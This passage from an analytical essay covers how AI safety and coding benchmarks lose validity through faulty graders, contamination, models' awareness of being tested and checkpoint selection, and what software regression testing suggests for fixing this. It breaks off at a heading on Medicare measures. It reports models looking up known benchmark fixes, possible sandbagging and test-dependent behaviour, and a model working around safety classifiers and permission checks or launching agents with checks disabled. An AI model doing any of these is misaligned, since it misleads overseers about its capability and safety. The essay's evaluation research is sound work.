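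SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the developers addressed it. The model changes the code, and a grader runs hidden checks that come mostly from the developers' original fix. Many of these checks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

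The new set had a safety purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks. In May 2025, Anthropic listed a hard subset of the benchmark among its autonomy tests.

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

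The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a check that accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. OpenAI calls such checks too narrow. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden checks imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description didn't include that name, so a working solution that used any other name crashed the grader. Another 18.8% of the problems had checks that were too wide, meaning that they tested for things missing from the description. For example, the developers of one mathematics library had fixed three bugs in a single change. The description given to the model covered only one of them, but the checks tested for all three. A further 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

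The 59.4% is a share of the problems that were hard for o3, not of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. That is well above the research group's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, as given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. So the plateau was probably due in large part to the grading, and anyone who took it as a sign that models' autonomy had stopped improving would have been falsely reassured.

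Auditing only the failures misses wrong solutions that the grader accepted. *SWE-ABS*, a project that *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarises, looked for these by writing stricter checks, which rejected about 20% of the accepted solutions from the 30 top-ranked systems and changed the rank of all 30. At that rate, a system scoring 80% would have a corrected score of 64%. Some of the stricter checks may themselves be too narrow, but the result suggests that the benchmark's two kinds of error, rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones, were of similar size. They would not cancel out neatly, because the first penalises models that solve problems in unusual ways and the second rewards careless models.

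### The contamination probe

OpenAI's other reason for withdrawing the benchmark was contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

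The company then tested for contamination more systematically. For every problem in the benchmark, it used GPT-5 to try to extract memorized details from three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the problem, the original fix and the hidden checks, and allowed it 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, another model judged how much new and specific information the target had revealed. Because GPT-5's questions could have given away the answer, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

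All three models reproduced details that would be hard to guess. GPT-5.2 wrote out the original fix when given a fragment of one problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited its description and fix.

A probe like this can prove that a model has seen a problem, but a failed probe is inconclusive because the questions may have been poor. The probe also doesn't estimate how many points the exposure adds to a score, and OpenAI published only examples, without the share of problems affected for each model. The 31 suspicious passes give a rough idea of the scale, since they are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test.

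Contamination and narrow checks make each other worse. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes a test that an equally good programmer would fail for not knowing the name, so higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores for this reason and urged other developers to do the same.

Developers can rewrite narrow checks, but they cannot easily make a trained model forget an answer. The practical remedy is to write new questions and protect them. OpenAI suggests putting datasets behind passwords and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers filter a document out of their training data.

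### SWE-bench Pro, the recommended successor

OpenAI told developers to report SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public set has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects, with human-written requirements. The same probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

OpenAI retracted the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and OpenAI had them reviewed twice. One review used AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, panels of five engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was roughly 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't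 flagged, so the true share could be higher.

By then the best models were scoring 80.3% on Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If the broken tasks had all been unsolvable, no model could have scored above 70%, so the best ones must have passed at least a third of them. One explanation is that some checks let incomplete solutions through. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

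Another explanation is that the models looked the answers up. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, a coding software company. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts at Pro, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's history, which the benchmark had left in the test environment. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

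Retrieved fixes made up about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points (63%), but its score fell by only 14 points when the routes were closed, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks unaided. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The test was therefore still roughly valid for Opus 4.6 but badly inflated the score of Opus 4.8, released a few months later, although nobody had changed a question. A developer that audits a test only when adopting it would miss this change.

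Other audits also found serious problems in Pro, though they counted different things. Datacurve, which had a competing benchmark to promote, found that Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a repair project, started from 119 tasks that users had complained about and revised 102. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that the project revised 75 of those because their checks were too narrow.

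The most thorough attempt at repair, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. However, 228 of the repairs were to the grading set-up or the test environment, and many of those only narrowed which checks the grader ran, so the 66% doesn't mean that OpenAI's 30% was too low by half.

When the hidden checks required something the instructions hadn't mentioned, the team rewrote the instructions rather than the checks, reasoning that weakening a check changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then tried to solve the task from the new instructions. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the checks. If the checks themselves were faulty, the team usually discarded the task. In the last round, 23 engineers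 spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, about two hours per task.

The repair worked and showed that the benchmark was saturated. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%. Broken tasks in the old version had hidden how little room for improvement was left. Dan and colleagues recommend the repaired set for comparing weaker models and as a regression test. They concede that their protocol, which stops a model from looking up a fix, can't stop it from using one it has memorized.

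OpenAI now recommends no particular replacement, as The Decoder noted, and asks for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, instead of taking tasks from old projects. That should help with contamination, at least for a while, but new tasks have faults too. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a Datacurve benchmark whose 113 prompts were written from scratch, and classed 29 of them as underspecified. Its rule for classing prompts this way is fairly loose, and an unclear prompt need not produce a wrong grade. In one case it describes, the official checks covered only a situation where both readings of the prompt gave the same result.

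Not all developers have followed OpenAI's lead. Anthropic's September 2026 card still had a heading for SWE-bench Pro in its chapter on general capabilities.

### The DNA synthesis screening test

SecureBio's DNA test, which Anthropic said in September 2026 it intended to drop, is a clearer case of bad grading because it wasn't also saturated. An automatic script scores each design on five criteria. Two are whether a company could make the fragments and whether they would get past screening. The other three concern whether the fragments would assemble into something that works. The headline result is the number of target pathogens, out of ten, for which a model meets all five criteria.

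| Model | First card with this result, 2026 | Targets met, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May, for comparison | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 1 |

The test scored Opus 4.8 well above Mythos Preview and Opus 5 well above Mythos 5, the reverse of what Anthropic's other evidence would predict. In May the company judged that Opus 4.8 was no stronger than Mythos Preview on biological risk, and in July that Mythos 5 was stronger than Opus 5. Anyone who distrusts a grader can check, without reading its code, whether it ranks clearly different models in the expected order.

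In May, Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview had taken a reasonable approach to the task and that the script had wrongly penalised it. The scores on individual criteria support this explanation. Mythos Preview matched or beat Opus 4.8 on all five except the fourth, where it scored 0.088 against 0.457, and that one low score reduced its total to zero. Anthropic added that it didn't rely on the test for decisions about its risk thresholds. It had chosen to develop tests for novel weapons before improving this one, though it hoped to improve its tests for known weapons later.

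With the June results, Anthropic wrote that it was not confident that differences in score reflected differences in real-world success. In July, it again attributed the variation between models to the grading. In September, it said the script might exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus.

The script could both reject good designs and accept bad ones, so neither Opus 5's score of 7 nor Mythos 5.1's score of 1 supports a conclusion. If it had only rejected good designs, a high score would still have meant something, and if it had only accepted bad ones, a low score would have. The low score is more dangerous to believe because it would suggest that Anthropic's newest model was worse at this task than one released in May.

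The September card also changed the threshold for "high concern". Until July, a model reached that level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all the criteria on every method for all ten pathogens. This made the threshold much harder to reach on a test that Anthropic was about to abandon, and the section on the test does not explain the change. The change probably had no practical effect, since Anthropic already applied the relevant safeguards, but readers comparing the cards could easily miss it.

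Better grading was possible in principle, for instance by having experts review the designs by hand, although nobody could safely confirm a design by building the virus. Anthropic evidently decided that the answer wasn't worth the effort. It published only an intention in September, and the place to look for the result is the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November.

### When the threat changes

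The DNA test had a second problem that a perfect script would not have fixed. Every model in the May, June and September results got full marks for evading screening, and Anthropic noted in May that it had not yet built tests against more capable screening systems. A full score therefore showed only that a model could get past the screening used in the test, and real companies may have improved their screening since then.

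Scores don't reveal this kind of change. A contaminated test may produce suspicious passes and a bad grader may rank models oddly, but a test of an outdated threat can give consistent, correctly graded results for years. Somebody has to compare its assumptions with current attackers, defences and products from time to time, and check whether any decision still depends on the results. None of Anthropic's decisions about safeguards depended on the results of the DNA test.

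Developers can usually update a test for a new threat, but they can't compare the new scores with earlier ones unless they run both versions on the same models, as Anthropic did with its virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic reasonably did not consider the differences meaningful, but they show that a later change of 0.03 or 0.04 could come from the update alone.

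### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, because the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. On capability tests, the worry is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1.

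Anthropic looks for awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. For each transcript from its automated behavioural audit, an investigating program examines the model's internal states and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

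| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit. The objection seems right, particularly as a high score already implies that awareness affected something.

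If awareness completely suppresses bad behaviour, and the 43% of transcripts that show it are otherwise like the rest, then all the observed failures come from the other 57%, and the true failure rate is about 1.75 times the measured one (1/0.57). For Opus 5 the factor would be about 1.5. If these assumptions held, even the worst case would be tolerable for most purposes, because a measured failure rate of 0.1% would become 0.175%.

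The second assumption is the weak one, because scenarios that tempt a model to do something terrible tend to be the least realistic. A model may therefore recognise as tests exactly those scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, and the audit could then record no failures, whatever the true rate. The judge may also fail to detect that a model recognised the test, even in a transcript that scores 5.

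Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. Jain describes a coding task based on a bug from 2019. The model tried to reproduce the bug, found that the software installed in the test environment no longer had it, and inferred that somebody had already fixed it. It then looked for the existing fix instead of writing its own. A developer who saw only the result would have overestimated the model's ability, and a developer measuring honesty might have overestimated how often it cheats in ordinary work.

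In its constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic accepts that the model will notice tests and asks it to act the same way regardless. This is sensible, but a developer can't confirm that the model does so by running another test it recognises. It would help to compare failure rates between transcripts with high and low scores for test awareness, and to dampen the model's internal sense of being tested and rerun the same scenarios. Developers could also use more realistic tests, such as CoBench.

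Monitoring real use partly avoids the difficulty. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored. But monitors catch only what they can recognise, and the same card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

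### Choosing checkpoints until one passes

A fixed suite can also lose value when a model's developer uses it repeatedly, even if no questions leak and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Developers test several snapshots of a model during training, and if one fails, they can adjust the training and try again. Critics argue that even a bad model will eventually pass if the developer keeps retrying, so a pass is weak evidence.

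Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of producing a hidden fault that every checkpoint shares. A faulty checkpoint passes the suite 10% of the time by luck, and a sound one passes 95% of the time. The developer releases the first checkpoint that passes.

| Checkpoints the developer is willing to try | Chance that the released model is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 14.0% |
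| 20 | 18.0% |

With 20 tries, the suite has barely improved on the original 20%.

One objection is that tests are meant to be used for selection. If each checkpoint independently has a 20% chance of having the fault, rejecting those that fail the test removes mostly faulty ones, and the released model's chance of being faulty stays at 2.6% however many checkpoints the developer tries. The argument therefore depends on whether the checkpoints differ in the fault itself or only, by chance, in their scores. Checkpoints from one run share nearly all their training data, which suggests that they share many faults, but a fault introduced late in training may well be missing from earlier checkpoints.

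The number of rejected checkpoints is therefore worth publishing. In the shared-fault example, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 2.6% chance of being faulty. The chance rises to 32% if one checkpoint failed before it, and to about 90% if two did. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the system card gives only the final pass.

Selecting the checkpoint with the best test score also inflates that score when all the checkpoints are equally safe. If ten checkpoints would each answer 98% of harmful requests safely in the long run, and their failures on a 500-prompt test are independent, the best of the ten will score about 99%. Its failure rate then appears to be half the true rate. Real checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, so the effect would be smaller.

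A developer can use the same bias to its advantage on capability tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. Chance variation in the scores then makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. The equivalent for a refusal test would be to report the worst score among the release candidates.

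Training against the suite is harder to correct for than choosing among checkpoints, because it changes the model. When staff write training examples in response to failures on a fixed set of prompts, the score rises whether the model learns the general lesson or only how to handle similar prompts. A developer can tell which happened by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model and running them once, on the checkpoint it has already chosen. If the model fails and the developer goes back to training, those tests have become part of the tuning, and the next candidate needs new ones.

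## What software teams lost and saved by cutting tests

Software companies had more tests than they could comfortably run long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured what happens when some of those tests stop running. Microsoft and Facebook found that they could skip a third or more of their test runs while letting through few or almost no faults, but some academic studies found that a smaller suite missed up to half of the failures. Whether the skipped tests ever run again explains much of the difference.

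Regression testing means running existing tests on a new version of a program to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. A typical software test feeds the program an input and compares the output with the expected one, so a single failure usually means something is wrong. The simplest policy is to rerun every test after every change, but this becomes impractical as the suite grows.

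### Three ways to run fewer tests

*Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) divides the alternatives into the three approaches named in its title, and a survey by Greca (2023) uses the same division.

Minimisation removes redundant tests, usually permanently. The team lists requirements, such as "some test must execute line 40", and notes which tests meet each one. It then looks for the smallest set of tests that meets them all. Finding that set is computationally hard, so teams use shortcuts such as greedy reduction.

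In test selection, a team runs only the tests relevant to a particular change. If an engineer edits the code that calculates sales tax, the team runs the tests that use that code and skips the rest for now. The choice applies only to that version of the program.

Prioritisation reorders the tests without removing any. Suppose ten tests take an hour each and one of them will fail. In a random order, the team waits 5.5 hours on average to see the failure. If the team can use past results to place that test somewhere among the first three, the average wait is two hours.

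The approaches overlap, because a team that sorts its tests and stops when time runs out has in effect selected which ones to run. If the same tests miss the cutoff every time, the team has also retired them without deciding to.

### Deleting tests for good

Early evidence on deletion was encouraging. Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of test set minimization on fault detection effectiveness*, generated random tests for ten common Unix programs and planted artificial faults in the code. They then removed tests that added nothing to the suite's coverage, meaning the share of the program's code that the tests execute. Yoo and Harman's survey gives the average results:

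| Coverage of the original suite | Tests removed | Loss in faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 70–75% | 7.8% | 0.01% |
| 80–85% | 17.4% | 0.38% |
| 90–95% | 44.2% | 1.45% |

Some of these losses are small because the team removed so few tests. The last row is more impressive because the team removed nearly half the tests and still missed hardly any faults. In a follow-up, mostly the same researchers used a larger program called space, an interpreter developed by the European Space Agency. This time the tests imitated real use, and the faults were real and came from the development logs. The average loss was still below 7.3%.

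The same year, Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (1998) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection*. They minimised 1,000 test suites for the Siemens suite, a standard collection of research programs. More than half of the reduced test suites lost over 50% of their ability to detect faults, and some lost all of it. The size of the original test suite did not help predict the loss.

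When Rothermel and several co-authors later tried a program called space, the average loss was only 8.9%, compared with 18.1% when they removed the same number of tests at random. The other team had found roughly the same loss on space, the only program both groups studied. Their disagreement therefore probably comes more from differences in the programs, tests and faults than from how they chose which tests to delete.

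Yoo and Harman relay several differences between the Siemens and Unix experiments. The Unix suites included a few tests that caught most or all of the faults, and a reduced suite that keeps one of those tests will lose very little of its ability to detect faults. The Unix faults were also easier to catch. In the Siemens experiments, fewer than a quarter of the tests could detect each fault, but only 41% of the Unix faults were that hard to catch.

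Deleting tests is riskier when faults are hard to catch. Suppose a team deletes 50 of its 100 tests at random. If only one test can catch a certain fault, the smaller suite misses that fault half the time. If five tests can catch it, the chance of missing it falls to 2.8%, and if 25 can, it is practically zero. An experiment full of easy faults will therefore make deletion look safe. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Unix suites lost only 0.39% of even their hardest group of faults. But that group includes faults that a fifth of the tests catch as well as faults that only one test catches.

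Both teams had to work with faults they already knew about. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, looked instead at what a smaller suite would have missed in real projects. They collected 1,478 failed builds (attempts to assemble and test a new version of a program) from 32 open-source Java projects. They then reduced the test suites from earlier versions of each project and checked which of the later failures the reduced suites would have caught.

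The reduced suites kept a little over half of the tests. Reducing the suites by coverage lost only 2.7% of detections of artificial faults, which a program creates by making small changes to the code. On the real failed builds, the loss was between 9.5% and 52.2%.

That range is wide because nobody knows how many separate faults caused each build to fail. One of the projects, a web framework called VRaptor, had 753 tests at one point, and the method kept 334 of them. In a later build, only one test failed, and the method would have deleted it, so the developers would have seen no failure. In another build, nine tests failed, and the reduced suite contained only one of them. All nine failures came from a single fault, which the developers fixed by changing one line, so one failing test would probably have been enough. The low estimates assume that every failed build has a single fault like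 this. The high estimates assume that each failing test has its own fault, and count the build as missed if any failing test is gone. For VRaptor as a whole, the average loss is 1.4% under the first assumption and 50.5% under the second.

The top of the range is therefore likely too pessimistic, but even the bottom is more than three times the loss on artificial faults. A bigger practical problem is that developers could not have told in advance whether their project would do well. Shi and colleagues tried to predict the loss from measurements available at the time of the reduction. At best, the share of tests kept explained 45% of the variation, and the loss on artificial faults explained 25%. The suite's record on earlier failed builds explained 57%, but a team has that record only after builds have failed.

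As the software changed over time, the loss grew in 11 projects, shrank in nine and stayed flat in eight, so a team could not simply plan to restore the old suite after a certain number of months.

Most of the tests never failed during the study, so someone who knew the future could have kept about 20% of them and missed no failures. It is hard to know in advance which tests to keep, and developers in these projects seldom tried. Of the 321 earlier versions the team examined, only eight had fewer tests than the version before.

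One way to reduce the risk is to delete a test only if it is redundant by two different measures of coverage. Yoo and Harman describe a method by Jeffrey and Gupta that does this. The resulting suites were larger than those based on one measure, but they kept more of their ability to detect faults.

### Microsoft's cost formula

Large companies have mostly chosen to skip tests on some runs. *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes THEO, a Microsoft system that skips a test when running it is expected to cost more than skipping it.

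THEO starts from the test's history in a particular setting, such as one branch (a parallel copy of the code) and one type of processor. If the test has run 100 times there, found 7 defects and raised 4 false alarms, THEO estimates a 0.07 chance that the next run finds a defect and a 0.04 chance that it raises a false alarm.

The cost of running the test is then

cost of running = machine time + (chance of a false alarm × cost of an inspection)

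Microsoft put machine time at $0.03 a minute and an engineer's inspection of a failed test at $9.60. If the test above takes ten minutes, a run costs $0.30 + 0.04 × $9.60, or about $0.68. The cost of skipping it is

cost of skipping = chance of a defect × $4.20 × hours of delay × engineers affected

where $4.20 is the average cost of an undiscovered defect per engineer per hour. Suppose that skipping the test would delay discovery by 24 hours and affect 50 engineers. A missed defect would cost $5,040, and 7% of that is about $353, so THEO runs the test. If the test had found only one defect in 10,000 runs, skipping it would cost about $0.50 and THEO would skip it. In this example, the break-even point is one defect in roughly 7,400 runs.

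If a test has never found a defect, the formula sets its chance of finding one to zero, so skipping it appears to cost nothing. THEO waits for 50 runs before it skips a test, but 50 runs without a defect are compatible with a true rate as high as 5.8%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. At that rate, skipping the test in the example would cost about $290 each time. The formula also doesn't account for how serious a defect is.

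Skipping tests is tolerable here because it only delays them. Changes to Windows pass through a series of branches on their way to the main version, and THEO may skip a test on one branch only if the same test will run on the same change on a later branch. Office has a single branch, so each test must run there at least every third day.

Herzig and colleagues evaluated the system by replaying more than 37 million past test runs and working out which ones it would have skipped.

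| | Windows | Office | Dynamics (business software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period replayed | 11 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Test runs skipped | 40.6% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
| Inspections avoided | 33.0% | 21.1% | 32.5% |
| Defects found late | 0.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| Net saving | $1.62 million | $0.11 million | $2.05 million |

Most of the Windows defects that escaped got past only one branch, and none reached the main version. Nearly all the money saved on Windows came from machine time. Dynamics tests run quickly, so cutting them saved only about $20,000 in machine time, but avoiding false alarms saved $2.3 million in engineers' time. An AI developer with cheap automated tests and busy reviewers may also save mostly on staff time.

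A replay can't show how engineers would have behaved with fewer tests, and it assumes that a test that caught a defect once would catch it again later. Microsoft's product teams thought that assumption was sound. The system skips fewer tests after a series of new defects, because those defects raise the estimated cost of skipping. Partway through the Windows replay, the share of skipped runs fell from nearly 55% to 40% because the quality of the incoming code dropped.

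### Facebook and Google

Facebook put a similar idea into daily use. Its older method ran every test that depended, directly or indirectly, on the files an engineer had changed. An average change to the company's mobile apps could trigger a quarter of all available tests, because many products share the same low-level libraries.

*Predictive Test Selection* (2018) describes a replacement for running every test that depends on the changed code. The system uses machine learning on past changes and test results to estimate how likely each of these tests is to fail, and runs only those most likely to fail. This cuts the number of tests run to about a third and halves the cost of computing infrastructure. The system still reports over 95% of individual test failures and flags more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change tends to break several tests, and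 one failure is enough to alert the engineer.

These figures describe a first check, run before a change joins the shared code. Facebook's own account, *Predictive test selection*, reports that every change is still tested exhaustively before it reaches users. The company also retrains the model regularly, because predictions based on older code soon go out of date. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) reports that T-Technologies caught over 95% of failures with 15% of the tests.

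Teams can skip so much testing because most test runs pass. Google has 4.2 million tests and runs them 150 million times a day, or about 35 times per test, and 99% of those runs pass (Micco, *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*). Even with that many runs, the company can't test every code change individually, according to *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017). Memon and colleagues also found that very few of Google's tests ever fail, and that those that do tend to be "closer" to the code they check, with fewer layers of other software in between.

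The rest may still be useful despite that finding. As with saturated refusal tests, a long record of passes could mean either that a test has stopped working or that it has had nothing to catch. Google and Facebook can partly avoid the problem by running such tests less often, but anyone who wants to delete them has to find out which explanation is right.

### Obsolete and unreliable tests

Deleting a test is least controversial when what it tests no longer exists. If a company removes the fax feature from its software, the test that sends a fax can no longer find any faults. Yoo and Harman report an early classification by Leung and White that counts a test as obsolete when the specification has changed and the expected output is now wrong, when the program has changed so that the test no longer exercises what it was designed to, or when the test no longer adds to coverage. In the first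 case, an engineer can often correct the expected output and keep the test.

The same classification has a category for tests of code that hasn't changed. Engineers don't need to run these tests on the current version, but they keep them because a later version may change that code. They are close to what an AI developer would call archived tests.

AI safety tests can become obsolete for the first two reasons. A developer may change its policy on what a model should answer, which makes some of the old grading wrong. A test may also stop measuring what it was built to measure, as SecureBio's DNA test did. But models rarely lose a subject the way software loses a feature. A developer that withdraws a web-browsing product can also drop its browsing tests, but it can't remove the topic of explosives from a language model and then safely delete the test.

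A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though neither the code nor the test has changed. The cause might be a slow network or two processes that occasionally finish in the wrong order. In a 2016 post on its testing blog, Google wrote that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that new cases appeared about as fast as engineers fixed old ones. Larger tests were flaky more often. In one week, Google found that 0.5% of its small tests, 1.6% of its medium ones and 14% of its large ones were flaky.

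Engineers usually respond to a failed test first by running it again. If a test fails 5% of the time for no good reason and engineers rerun each failure twice, both reruns will also fail in only one case in 400. Facebook reruns failed tests aggressively when it collects data for its model, because otherwise the model would learn to pick flaky tests instead of useful ones.

Teams commonly quarantine a test that remains unreliable. The test keeps running, or at least stays on a list for repair, but its failures no longer block a release, so one bad test doesn't hold everybody up. If the erratic results come from a real but intermittent fault, however, quarantine hides it. A quarantined test therefore needs an owner and a deadline for repairing or deleting it, or it will become clutter.

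### What changes when the program is a language model

Test selection works in software because engineers know which files they edited and which tests use those files. Retraining a language model alters numbers throughout the network, and no one can list the behaviours that will stay the same. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compared code-writing models before and after updates. Fine-tuning on cross-language datasets raised syntax errors by up to 12%, and merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%.

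Some changes to an AI product don't change the model, such as an update to a separate filter that blocks hacking requests. After that update, a developer could reasonably run only the tests that involve the filter. Fewer changes allow this than it seems, because anything that affects what the model reads may affect what it writes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes carefully choosing a small, frozen set of important cases and past failures at the start, then running all of it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the method of ranking retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. The set would check for weakened refusals, among other things.

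AI developers also have far less test history to learn from. A Google test that runs 35 times a day would complete THEO's 50 training runs in a day and a half. A developer that ran a safety test on 12 releases a year would need more than four years, and by then both the models and the test would probably have changed. Testing snapshots of a model during training would add runs, but those snapshots share many faults, so ten of them would provide much less information than ten separate models.

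*You've Changed* (2025) notes that random variation also complicates regression testing of applications built on language models, and that developers have to be ready for large samples. Flaky results in ordinary software often come from the test or the machine it runs on, and engineers are right to filter them out, but in a language model the variation often comes from the product itself. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a certain prompt 5% of the time. Under the two-rerun rule, testers would dismiss 399 out of every 400 such failures as flaky, although the model would give 50,000 dangerous answers if it received the prompt a million times. When testing refusals, testers should count how often the model fails across many attempts and should not let a later pass cancel an earlier failure.

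The opposite mistake is to treat every changed answer as a regression. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASPER* that a new model can be more accurate overall and still get some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. But an overall score is too coarse to show which behaviour has suffered. In an exploratory comparison of several model versions, Chishti (2026, *Test Before You Deploy*) found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal declines that overall metrics miss.

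Muse and colleagues sort test cases into groups, called slices, whose members are similar and which the current system either mostly passes or mostly fails. When the system changes, testers run a few cases from every slice. A program uses shifts in the system's behaviour on those cases to estimate which slices have probably got worse, so that those can be tested first. In trials with software that repairs bugs, this method found declining slices sooner than testing in random order did, for every dataset and testing budget they tried.

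A random order is an easy standard to beat. The method also depends on long logs of an agent's work, including how it moves between exploring the code, editing it and checking the result, but a refusal test may produce only a single short answer. Taking a few cases from every slice is still a sensible precaution, because it leaves no part of the suite unexamined.

Sampling is much less suitable for tests that models almost never fail. In the earlier example, the failure rate on a 500-prompt refusal test rises from 0.2% to 1%. If the developer runs only 50 of the prompts, it has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure after the rise, compared with 10% if the rate hasn't changed. A few prompts can show whether a model mostly passes a slice, but they can't reliably detect failures that occur once in a hundred prompts.

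Shi and colleagues found that reduced test suites for Java projects did well on artificial faults and considerably worse on real ones. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since one counts faults and the other counts failed builds, but the gap is too large to ignore. Choosing AI safety tests by running them on models deliberately trained to misbehave may also overstate how well the reduced suite works. A developer that does this should check the suite against real failures, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and expect it to miss more than the results on artificial failures suggest.

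The figures from Microsoft and Facebook offer little support for deleting safety tests, because neither company proposed to release software without first running the tests it had skipped. THEO's cost of a missed defect includes engineers' lost time but not harm to customers, which makes sense only if a later run catches the defect before release. OpenAI, by contrast, treated most of its GPT-5.5 results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and if nobody runs those tests on Pro, no later run can catch a fault that only Pro has.

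Running fewer tests early and all of them later does carry over to AI. A developer could test each training snapshot with only the tests most likely to fail, then run the full suite on the version it intends to release. Most of the saving would come during training, when the developer tests most often. If it chose the wrong early tests, it would lose time, but the full suite would still catch the faults they missed.

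Archived tests could follow a version of the Office rule, with a maximum gap between runs. If a developer ran each one on every fourth release, a regression that only an archived test could detect might persist through three releases before anyone noticed. For Office, the longest gap was three days, and the defects were still inside the company.

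## What happened when health services dropped quality measures

People may work differently once nobody measures part of their work, whereas deleting a software test doesn't change the program. Health services have the most evidence on how people respond when a measure is dropped. Their quality measures, such as the share of diabetic patients who have had an eye check, are also targets, and insurers and governments often pay for good results. Many scores rose and levelled off, and health services dropped some of those measures. Patients' records still showed what doctors did, so researchers could check whether performance held.

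### Medicare's rule for a "topped out" measure

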